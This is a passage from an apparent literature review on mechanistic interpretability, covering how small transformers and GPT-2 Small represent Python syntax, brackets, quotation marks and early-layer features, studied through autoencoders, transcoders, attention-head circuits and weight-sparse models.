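The researchers then used path patching to replace `'` with another token only on the direct path. Switching to "corro", one of the unexpected fragments, increased the activation slightly, by 0.108, as expected from the list. Moving gradually from the embedding of `'` to that of "VERY" first raised the activation and then lowered it. The model never receives a vector halfway between two token embeddings, so the slope at one token may be a poor guide to the activation at another.

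Attention in layer 1, which includes head 1.6, made a negative contribution overall. The researchers attribute this mostly to the layer's constant output bias and looked only briefly at its heads. That bias is the same for every text, so it is irrelevant to what the heads add on this token, and head 1.6 could still have a role.

### Dense links between the two layers

The researchers also described the dictionary feature in terms of features from the first MLP, by taking the dot product of $n$ with each direction in that layer's autoencoder. The top match, feature 81, also fires on `'` after `':`, but it often fires strongly where the dictionary feature fires weakly, and vice versa. Much of the processing that recognises a dictionary value therefore seems to happen in layer 0.

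Of the earlier features, 512 had scores more than two standard deviations from the mean, although the researchers had hoped that just a few would account for the later feature. A normal distribution over 16,384 features would put about 370 above the upper threshold, or about 750 beyond either threshold. The result suggests that no small group dominates the weights. It doesn't mean that hundreds of features contribute at once, because only the small fraction that are active on a given token contribute there.

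The dense links could reflect how the model computes, or they could arise because the researchers trained their autoencoders separately. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) jointly trained one autoencoder on an MLP's input and another on its output, with a penalty on how much each output feature changes with each input feature. In Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, this greatly reduced the number of strong links and made the reconstructions only slightly worse. The links were also much sparser in trained models than in copies with random weights, which suggests that the method detects something the models learned.

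The gain may vary between layers. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) removed links between features in order of importance and measured how quickly the model's predictions changed. In a four-layer toy model trained on Shakespeare, the joint method improved the total score by 8.5% over separately trained autoencoders, but it did worse in the first and last layers. Their own design, which lets later autoencoders reuse features from earlier ones, improved scores by about 60% relative to the number of possible links, although the larger dictionaries also had more links in total. Separate training therefore probably accounts for some of the density in GELU-2L, but nobody has retrained that model's autoencoders to find out how much.

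### Where the approximation fails

Feature 10996, another GELU-1L feature, fires on `'t` in words such as "doesn't" and, more weakly, on misspellings such as "dont". On one example, the approximation wrongly made attention seem almost irrelevant, because the estimated contribution through the heads from all tokens except the start-of-text marker was only 0.34.

The researchers then used resample ablation, replacing the attention layer's output with its output from a text on which the feature doesn't fire. The feature's activation changed by 1.12, so attention did matter, but they don't know what it contributes. The snippets can't show whether the feature depends on the fragment before `'t`, such as "don" or "can", because `'t` almost never appears without one.

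The two results most likely disagree because the gradient uses each neuron's slope at the original input, while swapping the attention output can move neurons far enough to switch them on or off. Some of the gap could also come from the start-of-text marker. The 0.34 leaves it out, but the swap replaces everything the heads contributed, including what they took from the marker.

To see how far the approximation holds, the researchers computed $n$ for this feature on a strongly activating example and added it to the MLP's input at the end of a prompt made up of "The quick brown fox" and one of five words. They also computed a new gradient at each word and measured its cosine similarity with the gradient at "doesn't", where 1 means the directions are identical.

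| Last word | Raw score before | Raw score after | Cosine, rescaling fixed | Cosine, rescaling included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| testing | −1.45 | 1.44 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| test | −0.95 | 2.46 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| eat | −0.64 | 3.72 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| will | 1.11 | 6.16 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| dont | 2.52 | 8.63 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

Adding $n$ raises the score by amounts ranging from 2.9 for "testing" to 6.1 for "dont", with the largest increases where the feature already fires. If the MLP were linear, the increase would be the same in every row.

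The dictionary feature behaves similarly. Across 48 examples, gradients from the highest-scoring half had an average cosine of 0.70 with one another, compared with 0.11 between the two halves. The approximation also predicted the effects of adding single layer 0 features well on the prompt `{'name': '`, but not on a prompt where the dictionary feature was inactive. This limits the search for hidden triggers, which are tokens that nobody expects to activate the feature. A de-embedding list is a good source of candidates, but each candidate has to be tested by running the model.

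The last two columns of the table concern layer normalisation, the rescaling step before the MLP. Dunefsky and Cohan argue that this step should barely affect the direction of $n$. They prove that including it turns a random direction in 512 dimensions by less than about 5 degrees on average. In their tests, the cosine between the directions with and without the step never fell below 0.998.

But a feature that detects the current token doesn't have a random direction. Rescaling cancels changes in the length of the residual vector, so the gradient through the rescaling removes the part of $n$ along that vector. In a small model, the current token's embedding can make up much of the vector, so the removed part may be what detects the token.

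The researchers recommend treating the rescaling factor as a constant, but their comparisons with zero ablation don't support this as a general rule. Treating it as constant gave somewhat better estimates for the dictionary feature on its strongest examples, but worse ones for the `'t` feature. The estimates failed completely for a feature that fires on "it is".

Farnik and colleagues report results more favourable to linearity. When they lowered one input feature at a time by 1 (the median activation was 2.5), the gradient correctly predicted the size of the change in an output feature for 97.7% of input-output pairs. Their training pushes most of these gradients towards zero, so many of the correct predictions are presumably of almost no change. Changing one feature is also a much smaller intervention than replacing the whole attention output, so this result is compatible with the failure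 on `'t`.

### Tracing a feature without gradients

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) object in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that gradient methods describe the links between features only for a given input. If a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one text, the gradient on that text can't show whether English surnames would activate the later feature on another. Averaging over many texts gives a general picture but loses the information about each one.

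Their alternative is a transcoder, a wider MLP trained to imitate the original with only a few of its neurons active at once. Each of these neurons serves as a feature. The contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

$$z_i \,(d_i^\top e_j)$$

where $z_i$ is the earlier feature's activation, $d_i$ is the direction it writes and $e_j$ is the direction the later feature reads. Only $z_i$ depends on the text. De-embedding becomes $W_E^\top e_j$, which requires no gradient and no chosen example. The transcoder is itself an approximation, though, and Dunefsky and colleagues consider it about as unfaithful to the model as an ordinary autoencoder. They also treat attention patterns as fixed.

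The researchers tested the method by trying to identify features in GPT-2 Small without seeing the text that activated them. For one feature, the contributions at the current position came from earlier features whose top de-embedding tokens were semicolons. The contributions through attention came from features for years, surnames and an opening bracket. The researchers guessed that the feature fires on semicolons inside citations, and the snippets that activated it most confirmed this. As with the Python string feature, information about the punctuation mark came from the current position, and information about the context came through attention heads.

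Dunefsky and colleagues describe a bias in which a researcher who has read the snippets looks only for circuits that fit them. Working blind, without reading the snippets, guards against this. The researchers who traced the two Python features had read the top snippets first, so they knew which tokens to expect, but they reported the results that didn't fit, including the Hindi character and the unexplained fragments on the direct path.

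## Python syntax in attention heads studied without autoencoders

An autoencoder can introduce patterns that are not in the original model, so a label for a code feature is more credible if a different method finds the same behaviour in the heads. Researchers have looked for Python syntax by reading weights, classifying attention patterns and swapping activations between prompts. They have also trained models with so few connections that a person can draw every one used in a simple task. This work has found heads that help predict code without copying earlier tokens, including one that also does induction. It also shows that labels such as "bracket matching" can overstate what a head does.

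### Python rules in the weights

In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, two tables describe much of a head's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues combine the query and key matrices with the token embeddings to get the first table, which scores every pair of current and earlier tokens. They combine the value and output matrices with the embeddings and $W_U$ to get the second, which gives the effect of each earlier token on each possible next token. Skip-trigrams, the three-token rules of one-layer models, appear as large entries in these tables.

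Some of the skip-trigrams concern Python, and Schoeninger (2023) lists two in reading-group notes on the paper. If `open` came earlier and the current token is a comma, the head makes `r`, `w`, `rb` and `wb` more likely, which are modes for reading or writing a file. If a line break with two tabs came earlier and the current token is a line break with one tab, the head makes `else`, `elif` and `except` more likely, which can only follow an indented block. Neither case involves copying, because the tokens it makes more likely need not have appeared before.

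The second table gives each earlier token the same effect, no matter which later token the head attends from. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely. In Python, a head that attended to `open` from both the opening bracket and the comma would promote file modes after both, although the first argument should be a file name.

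Skip-trigrams also compete for the head's attention. *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams* shows this with a task equivalent to learning the four strings ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. T and F are equally likely after Q given only one of the earlier letters, so no skip-trigram helps, but two heads in one layer can solve the task. One head attends to B if it is present and otherwise to C or D, so B can block the effect of the other letters. A contributor to the original framework accepts the example and compares it to proteins competing for a binding site. A large entry for `open` is therefore a good reason to test a head on real code, but doesn't guarantee the head will use that rule in a given file.

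### One head with several attention patterns

Head 1.4 of attn-only-4l, the small code model with four attention layers and no MLPs, does induction in some places and behaves differently elsewhere. In 2023, researchers ran the model on 5,000 prompts from its training data and classified about 5 million rows of the head's attention pattern. Each row contains the attention weights from one position to itself and all earlier positions. They labelled a row if one simple behaviour accounted for at least 95% of it.

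The head most often attended to the last few tokens. It was also often inactive, with its attention on the markers at the start or end of a text, and some rows mixed induction with attention to recent tokens. Many rows remained unclassified, including about 87% of those where the current token was a line break followed by three or seven spaces.

When the researchers read examples of these unclassified rows, they often found the head attending from one indented line to an earlier line with a larger indent. This invented snippet has a suitable position:

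```python
class Stack:
    def push(self, item):
        self.items.append(item)
    def pop(self):
```

The line-break token before `def pop` includes three spaces and the one before `self.items` includes seven, probably because the last space of each indent belongs to the next token. At the break before `def pop`, the head would attend to the break before `self.items`. If it were doing exact induction, it would instead attend to the `def` of the first method, because that `def` followed an earlier line break with three spaces.

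The researchers believe that this pattern accounts for most of the unclassified rows at those two tokens, but they didn't add it to the classifier, so they have no count of these rows. The pattern resembles the skip-trigram for `else`, which also pairs a smaller indent with an earlier, larger one. Perhaps the head records that a block of code has ended. The researchers made little progress in working out how the head produces the pattern.

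They tested whether the attention pattern matters. For each of three behaviours, they wrote a template for Python-like prompts with a fairly obvious next token. At the position where the behaviour occurs, they then forced the head to attend only to the start token.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, before → after | Mean probability of correct token, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
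| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to a larger indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to the previous token | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

The fall to 80% understates the effect on previous-token prompts, because the correct token lost more than half its probability but usually remained the most likely token.

This ablation is fairly gentle because the head often attends to the start token anyway, so the rest of the model receives a typical kind of output. The researchers also redirected the head's attention at every other position in the prompts, one at a time. In the induction prompts, this lowered the correct token's probability by less than 5 percentage points, compared with about 20 at the important position. In the other prompts, the effect was negligible. The damage therefore depends on what the head does at one particular token.

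Copying doesn't easily explain the indentation result. If the head copied the token it attends to, it would promote another line break right after the current one, which would rarely be correct. But the head could be copying information that layer 0 had stored at that position. The researchers also didn't try the same ablation on other heads, and prompts built to display a behaviour can't be used to measure how much it matters in ordinary code. Even so, this is better evidence that an induction head can have a syntactic role than the three code features provide for head 1.6 of GELU-2L, because it identifies both where the head attends and the position where that attention matters.

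### Argument names in docstrings

The researchers had a reason to look closely at head 1.4. It had already turned up in two different roles in a circuit for docstrings, the descriptions that programmers put inside Python functions. A circuit is a small set of components that together carry out a task. Here is an invented example of the task:

```python
def update(self, load, size, files, last):
    """Refresh the local copy.

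    :param load: first batch
    :param size: total count
    :param
```

The next word should be "files", because the docstring lists the arguments in the same order as the definition. The four-layer model gets about 75% of such cases right. The researchers found this task by searching for code on which that model did much better than a similar three-layer one.

It could do so by matching the previous argument or by counting lines, and the researchers are fairly sure it does both. To isolate the matching method, they added extra argument names to the definition so that counting lines would give the wrong answer. The model then chose the correct name 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

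They located the circuit with activation patching, the kind of swap between runs that traced the "board" feature in GELU-2L back to layer 0. They altered one kind of information at a time, such as the answer in the definition or the earlier names in the docstring. They then looked for the layers, positions and heads whose altered activations made the model favour the correct name less. In the example above, the circuit works like this:

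1. In the definition, head 1.4 attends from the comma after "size" back to "size" and writes information about that name at the comma.
2. Head 2.0 moves the information from the comma to "files". The position of "files" now records which argument came before it.
3. In the docstring, head 1.4 acts as an induction head. It attends from the last "param" to "size", which followed the previous "param", and brings information about "size" to the current position.
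4. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use the matching information about "size" to attend to "files" in the definition, and copy it into the prediction.

The researchers then kept these four heads and four supporting ones, and replaced the outputs of all the others with outputs from altered prompts. Accuracy was 42%, and adding three more heads raised it to 58%. The original eight are useful but incomplete. Removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy from 56% to 72%, so some heads interfere with the task, and the full model's score is an imperfect benchmark for these smaller sets of heads.

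The circuit copies names in a way that a strict induction test would miss. Each "param" comes before a different name, so "files" has never followed the current token. A feature that predicted the next argument this way would have a low induction pass rate, even though the model gets the name from earlier in the text. This mechanism probably can't explain the variable-name feature in GELU-2L, which has only two attention layers.

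Head 1.4's role depends partly on the current token. In short prompts that placed random words between two copies of a token, the head performed induction when that token was "param" or a line break with six spaces. When it was a comma, the head mostly attended to the comma itself and a few tokens before it. For most ordinary words, it attended only to the start token. Context also matters, since a comma after an equals sign did produce induction, which might help with default values such as `size=None`.

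Head 1.4 also has to distinguish "load" from "size", since both follow a "param". Swapping the position information of the two names made little difference, but swapping head 0.4's attention pattern at the two names reversed the preference. Head 0.4 pays less attention to the start token as the text gets longer, so its output indicates roughly how far into the text a token is. Explaining why head 1.4 attends to the right name therefore requires looking at head 0.4 in the previous layer.

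The researchers also found that a seemingly neutral wording change can confound an experiment. They once replaced "param" with "arg", expecting the two to be equivalent, and later realised that the model treats "param" specially. Anyone who writes controlled prompts to test a code feature could make the same mistake.

### Closing a string in a model with few weights

Another approach is to train a model whose heads are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI with most of their weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and zeroed the rest. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained these models entirely on Python code generated by other language models.

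The researchers made 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same quotation mark that opened it. The next token should be `")` after `print("hello` and `')` after `print('hello`.

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task well when they mean-ablated all the others, fixing each at its average activation. A node is a single neuron, one dimension of a head's query, key or value, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the correct token. At the same loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a comparable dense model, an ordinary model whose weights are mostly nonzero.

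The string circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. It works in two steps.

1. Two neurons in the first MLP read the opening token. A "quote detector" is positive for both `("` and `('`, while a "quote type" neuron is positive for `("` and negative for `('`.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the quote type as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so later tokens attend to the opening quotation mark and bring back its type.

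Suppose the opening token has an attention score of 5 and nine other tokens have scores of 0. After the softmax, the opening token gets $e^5/(e^5+9) \approx 0.94$ of the attention. If its value is +1 for a double quotation mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens' values are 0, the head's output is +0.94 or −0.94. A positive output makes the model more likely to predict `")`, and a negative one makes it more likely to predict `')`.

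We can describe the head's role as a rule of Python syntax and identify the weights that implement it. The head isn't performing induction, because it uses no earlier match for the current token, or simple copying, because the opening and closing tokens differ. The researchers found the units they labelled without training an autoencoder.

When Gao and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, the model still did the task nearly perfectly, so the circuit is sufficient. Across their tasks, ablating only a circuit's nodes severely harmed performance, so the circuits are also necessary. To test the simplification about the query, they held the query constant over the whole training distribution. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero.

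They also looked at how the circuit's nodes behave on ordinary Python code. One output of the head is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. This pattern supports a label much more strongly than results on a handful of task prompts would. However, they chose this node because it was unusually clear, and some other nodes in the circuit have mixed roles.

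There is some evidence that ordinary models represent quotation marks much as sparse ones do. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense four-layer one, with linear maps between their activations. They gave the models a double-quoted string, changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type to "single" and mapped that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

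Another of their tasks combines matching and syntax. The model sees either `current = set()` or `current = ""`, and later has to continue `current` with `.add` or `+=`. One head copies the variable's name onto the token that creates the set or string. A later head uses the name to find that token and retrieve the variable's type. This name matching is similar to induction, but the model can predict `.add` even if it hasn't appeared before.

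### Small circuits can be misleading

Even if a circuit is sufficient for a task, the full model may not use it. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the finding that sparse models tend to have smaller circuits, this time in models trained on simple English stories. But it also shows that the pruning method can find readable circuits that the full model doesn't use.

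In one test, the correct answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, a rule the model had no reason to learn. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". A search over thousands of nodes can find some combination that gives almost any desired answer, although a larger circuit is a useful warning that the model may not have learned the rule.

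Pruning also changed how the model did the real task. In the original model, a head attended strongly to the name. The pruned version had no query or key nodes and attended equally to every token, which worked because the remaining values were large only on names. The same shortcut would be possible for quotation marks. In the ten-token example, equal attention would give an output of +0.1 or −0.1, still with the correct sign, and a later rescaling step could make up for its small size.

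Gao and colleagues' string circuit does include the key, and they checked their descriptions of its nodes by swapping activations. They also used mean ablation, whereas the critique used zero ablation, which usually produced much smaller circuits. The critique is therefore not direct evidence against the string circuit, but a nonsense task in Python would be a useful control. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing, which requires that performance stay the same when a node's value is replaced with any other value that supposedly means the same thing.

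Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started from individual weights instead of tasks. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short Python function to mark the tokens where the removal mattered. This function plays the same role as the hand-written proxy for the "board" feature. To pass, it had to mark no more than half the tokens and account for at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss. Restoring the weight only at unmarked tokens also had to recover no more than 25% of that effect.

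For the sparse Python model, 37% of the sampled nonzero weights passed on the text used to write the function, but only 15% passed reliably across ten new samples. The figures for Pythia-70m, a small dense model, were 12% and 0.4%. Sparse training therefore helps a good deal, though most nonzero weights still lack a reliable short description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled only MLP weights, so these percentages may not hold for attention weights.

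### Bracket depth

A head or feature in a code model should be labeled "tracks open brackets" only if it distinguishes brackets that are still open from those that have already closed, and counts nested brackets correctly.

Gao and colleagues found a circuit that comes close. The task is to end a Python list with `]` if it is flat or `]]` if it is nested. A head in layer 2 detects opening brackets and spreads its attention almost evenly over the text, so its output is roughly

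$$\text{depth signal} \approx \frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

A head in layer 4 then applies a threshold to the depth signal. The head normally attends to an attention sink, which absorbs attention without contributing information. If the signal is high enough, the head attends to the text instead and promotes `]]`.

The formula predicts two kinds of mistake. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give a signal of 0.1, but two in 80 tokens give only 0.025, which is less than the 0.05 from one bracket in 20. As predicted, the sparse model mistakes long nested lists for flat ones, as do ordinary dense models of similar ability. When the researchers put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, the sparse model also wrongly predicted `]]`. The circuit computes the density of opening brackets, which is a useful signal of nesting depth in typical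 code.

A label based only on a head's next-token effects can be wrong, as a head in a much simpler model shows. In 2026, a researcher trained a small character-level transformer on texts by Nietzsche, not code. Head 5.0 had the highest copying score of the model's 24 heads, 0.615 compared with 0.35 for the next highest. The score is the sum of the real parts of the eigenvalues of the matrix that maps attended tokens to next-token effects, divided by the sum of the eigenvalues' magnitudes. A score near 1 suggests that attending to a token usually makes that token more likely to come next.

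The weights also suggested that the head had learned some grammar. Attending to an opening bracket raised the logit of a closing bracket, while attending to a closing bracket lowered the logit of an opening one. From these effects alone, it would be reasonable to label the head "closes open brackets".

But the head didn't reliably attend to the brackets that needed closing. In the string `A (B (C) D`, only the first bracket is still open, yet the head attended more to the second opening bracket. In general, it favoured the latest bracket, whether or not it was still open. A similar hypothesis about quotation marks also failed, because the head was doing induction instead. The tests used only a handful of prompts, but this example shows that the head doesn't reliably track depth. Its value and output matrices could help close a bracket, but its query and key matrices don't reliably direct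 attention to the one that needs closing.

In other models, bracket matching can depend heavily on one head. *SMolLM* (2026) studies small transformers that write molecules as strings of characters, in which brackets mark branches. The models apply the same block of four heads eight times. In the larger model, ablating one head on the first pass raised bracket errors by 23 percentage points but left errors in chemical rings and valence at their normal level. This is good evidence that the head's role is connected to brackets rather than to valid strings in general. Ablating any other head had little effect. In a smaller model, no head was nearly as important, and the one that mattered most varied between training runs.

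Parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weight matrices into simpler components, also finds candidates for this role. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes 14 components of an attention output matrix that are active at a single token. Two seem to fire whenever an opening delimiter, particularly an angle bracket, remains unclosed, and eight others respond to angle brackets or related markup. This independently supports the idea that attention layers carry information about code structure. To confirm that the two components track unclosed delimiters, one could compare texts that contain the same opening bracket, with and without its closing bracket, and check that the components turn off when the bracket closes.

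## Syntactic features in the early layers of GPT-2 Small

The early layers of GPT-2 Small, unlike those of GELU-2L, are far from the output. Kissane and colleagues surveyed all 144 heads, 12 in each layer, and found that the features tied to heads in layers 0 to 3 are mostly syntactic: they depend on particular tokens or on one token following another. Most of these features concern English prose. They are useful examples of what early heads do besides induction, but their effects on the next token are hard to interpret.

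### The survey

For each head, one member of the team took the ten features with the highest head attribution scores, read their dashboards and grouped the features that seemed related. A group that covered most of the ten suggested a role for the head. An interim version of the survey, *We Inspected Every Head In GPT-2 Small using SAEs* (robertzk, 2024), came out in March 2024.

The annotator mostly did not know which heads other researchers had already studied. The roles in the survey still matched earlier findings for several of these heads, including head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens. This agreement is good evidence that the method can find real roles.

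The survey covers at most 120 features per layer, ten for each of 12 heads, which is only 0.5% of a dictionary of 24,576. The ranking also favours features concentrated in one head, so it would rarely include a feature spread evenly over the layer. Kissane and colleagues call the ranking an imperfect proxy. On a few random heads it mostly agreed with a ranking based on DFA, but the two differed more for some heads, such as 8.5.

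### Tokens, phrases and topics

The features in layers 0 to 3 include these kinds:

| Kind of feature | Examples | Heads where it stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | "of", Roman numerals | 0.1, whose top six features are all variants of "of" |
| Token after a given letter | After "S" in layer 0, after "L" in layer 1 | None named |
| Short phrase | After "not", "just" or "never" | 2.0 |
| Short phrase | After "both", "all" or "every" | 2.3 |
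| Repeated token | Any token that appeared earlier | 0.5 (nine of ten features) and 3.0 (eight of ten) |
| Context | Cars, solar power, headlines, sequential lists | 0.9 and 2.7 |

It is odd that an attention head writes a feature for "of", because the residual stream already contains the current token. The six variants in head 0.1 presumably differ in what came before the word, but the survey doesn't label them separately.

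Neuronpedia, an online database of autoencoder features, labels a similar feature in layer 1 "common preposition 'of'" and lists it as active on 0.098% of tokens. "Of" makes up roughly 2% of the tokens in English text, so the feature can fire on only about one "of" in 20. The label must therefore leave out some condition that determines when the feature fires.

A feature for the token after a given letter needs a head to carry information forward by one position. Kissane and colleagues show a clear example in layer 2 of a similar feature for a whole word, which fires on whatever follows "Dave", as in "Dave Grohl" and "Dave Chappelle". This isn't induction, because "Dave" needs to appear only once. A code model could use the same mechanism to mark the token after `def` or an opening bracket.

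Features for repeated tokens can also be more specific than their group name suggests. One in layer 3 fires on a repeated token if the earlier copy was next to "and" or "or". Its printed label has the order backwards, describing the token as one that "was previously followed by" one of these words. Checking the source tokens is enough to correct this, because in the snippets that activate the feature most, the earlier copy comes just after the conjunction, as in "and Flores" and "or referring".

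The features become more abstract in the middle of the model. From layer 4, there are groups for related verbs and more complex grammar, and head 7.9 has features for phrases that give reasons. Layer 9 has some of the most complex groups, such as those for what is happening to time or what people do with their eyes. Layer 11 mostly returns to grammatical adjustments and common word pairs. Punctuation features also appear near the output. Those of head 10.4 involve separators such as the colon in a time and the hyphen in a phone number, and are closer to the punctuation feature in GELU-2L than anything listed for layers 0 to 3.

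### What an early feature does to the prediction

The logit weights of an early feature can be impossible to interpret. The "of" feature in layer 1 most strongly raises the logits of "emonic", "undred" and "GHz", which are neither "of" nor words that usually follow it.

In other cases the list is readable but misleading. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports that in shallow layers the listed tokens often resemble the tokens that activate the feature. Anyone who reads such a list as a prediction would conclude that the model expects the current word to repeat.

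In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured input and output scores for 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. The input score is the share of a feature's strongest activating tokens that are also among the top 20 tokens in its logit-lens list. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the prompt "In my experience," and measured how far one of those 20 tokens rose in rank and probability. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between.

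One of their examples is a layer 8 feature that fires on "primary" and whose top logit lens tokens are variants of "primary". Its output score is 0.000005. When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". So the feature affects the next token through later layers, which treat it as information about the current word. The output score misses this effect because "school" isn't among the top logit lens tokens. A score near zero therefore shows that the logit lens gives the wrong tokens, not that the feature has no effect on the next token.

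To find such a role in GPT-2 Small, one can trace how later layers use the feature. Kissane and colleagues built a tool for this, which they call recursive direct feature attribution. It holds the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed and works backwards:

1. Choose an active attention feature and split its activation by source position, as in ordinary DFA.
2. At one of those positions, split the contribution among the features of a residual-stream autoencoder.
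3. Split one of those features among the earlier parts of the model that wrote to the stream.
4. If one of these is an attention layer, split its output into attention features, choose one and repeat.

The researchers ran this on the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", starting from a layer 10 feature at the end of the prompt. The largest contribution, 0.52, came from the position of "is". The trace led back to the "follows Dave" feature from layer 2, which fires at that position. This feature may help the model choose "he" several words later, which a list of tokens likely to come after "Dave" would not reveal.

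This example follows only one path through one prompt, and the residual-stream feature that they followed at "is" contributed only 0.06 of the 0.52. The tool also can't trace back through an MLP, and the largest contribution to that feature came from the MLP in layer 5.

The evidence is stronger for the layer 3 feature involving "and". On the prompts about John and Mary, removing this feature had a larger effect at the repeated name than removing any other feature in that layer. The feature indicates where the name first appeared, rather than predicting a particular name, and later heads can use that position to choose between the two names.

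### Early features as rules

In the first layer, a head reads only token embeddings and positions, so one can try to replace a feature's label with explicit rules about tokens. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) did this for GPT-2 Small in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They trained a separate autoencoder on every head, so their features aren't the ones in the survey.

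They use features of the head's input, with directions $d_k$, to explain an output feature with encoder direction $u$. Two numbers describe each possible rule:

$$\text{value score}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u, \qquad \text{attention score}(q,k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K d_k$$

The value score measures how much the output feature changes when the head attends to a token with input feature $k$. The attention score measures how strongly a current token with feature $q$ attends to that earlier token. When both are high, the rule is a skip-trigram like those Elhage and colleagues found, except that its output is a feature instead of a next token. For one layer 0 feature, a single rule with an earlier "If" and a current "then" accounts for most of the behaviour.

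Most features need far more than that. Friedman and colleagues find that about 100 rules describe a majority of features well, and that the rules work best in the early layers. The scores somewhat overstate how well the rules work, because the test compared each feature's strongest examples with random text where it was inactive. Random text rarely contains near misses, such as a passage with an "If" and a "then" that doesn't activate the feature.

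The method also finds exceptions that a rater would probably miss. One layer 0 feature fires on "com" after "://", but not if "twitter" appears in the text, because "twitter" draws attention away from "://". The plausible label "the end of a web address" leaves out this exception.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "://" has an attention score of 3 and ten other tokens each have a score of 0. After the softmax, "://" gets $e^3/(e^3+10) \approx 0.67$ of the attention. If its contribution at full attention would be 1 and the feature's bias is −0.4, the activation is 0.27. If the web address instead includes "twitter", adding a token with a score of 4 and no contribution of its own, the share for "://" falls to 0.24, the sum becomes −0.16, and the feature turns off.

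The top 20 snippets can't show an exception like this, because the feature is weak or inactive where the exception applies. Friedman and colleagues found possible exceptions for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer. They tested them by adding the distracting token to the start of texts that activated a feature. On average, the activation fell, and it fell further with each extra copy. The exceptions matter less often in real text, where between 5% and 25% of the examples that fitted a rule also contained the distracting token.

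They also found a few features that depend on counts. One in head 0.10 tends to fire more strongly when "games" appears several times. A rater could easily label it "text about games" and miss that it responds to repetition.

### How many early features are readable

Separately from the survey, two raters judged 30 random live features from each layer, as they had for GELU-2L.

| Layer | Judged interpretable | 95% confidence interval | Active features per token | Loss recovered |
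|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 82.2% to 99.9% | 3 | 99% |
| 1 | 87% | 69.3% to 96.2% | 20 | 78% |
| 2 | 97% | 82.8% to 99.9% | 16 | 90% |
| 3 | 77% | 57.7% to 90.1% | 15 | 84% |

The interval for layer 0 fits 28 features out of 29, so the raters may have left one out.

These samples are large enough to show that most live features in each layer looked interpretable to the raters, but too small to rank the layers. The biggest gap is between layer 2, with one unreadable feature, and layer 3, with seven. If eight unreadable features were distributed at random between two samples of 30, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time, and the 12 layers give 66 pairs in which one could occur.

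When the layers are pooled, about 89% of the sampled features in layers 0 to 3 were interpretable, compared with 75% in layers 4 to 11. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. However, the share does not drop immediately after layer 3, since 97% of the sampled features in layer 4 were interpretable. Part of the difference may arise because raters can recognise a feature that fires on "of" more easily than one that fires on an abstract pattern.

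High scores on these measures don't guarantee that an autoencoder works on a particular task. On the John and Mary prompts, Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention output of one layer at a time with its reconstruction. The model's preference for the correct name stayed about the same for layers 1 to 6 but dropped noticeably for layer 0, despite that layer's scores of 97% and 99%. The researchers don't know why. The layer 0 autoencoder has only three features active on an average token, so it may leave out details that matter for these prompts but hardly affect the average loss.

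### How many roles a head has

The estimate that about 90% of the heads have several roles comes from the same survey. The 14 exceptions include three early heads, 1.5, 2.9 and 3.2. In another eight heads, all but one or two of the ten features fit a single role. If we count those heads as having a single role too, the share with several roles falls to 85%.

Kissane and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound, since a head's top ten features can miss a role. Some heads known to take part in the John and Mary task showed no sign of it in their top ten. But the figure could also be too high, because one stray feature is enough to classify a head as polysemantic. The classification also depended on a single annotator. In head 5.10, all ten features track some context, and the annotator counted the head as polysemantic because the contexts were unrelated. Someone else could reasonably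 call it a general context head.

*Copy Suppression* describes head 10.7 in the same model as having one main role across the whole training distribution. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that token's logit. This account explains 76.9% of the head's impact. The head would appear to have thousands of roles if it were described one token at a time.

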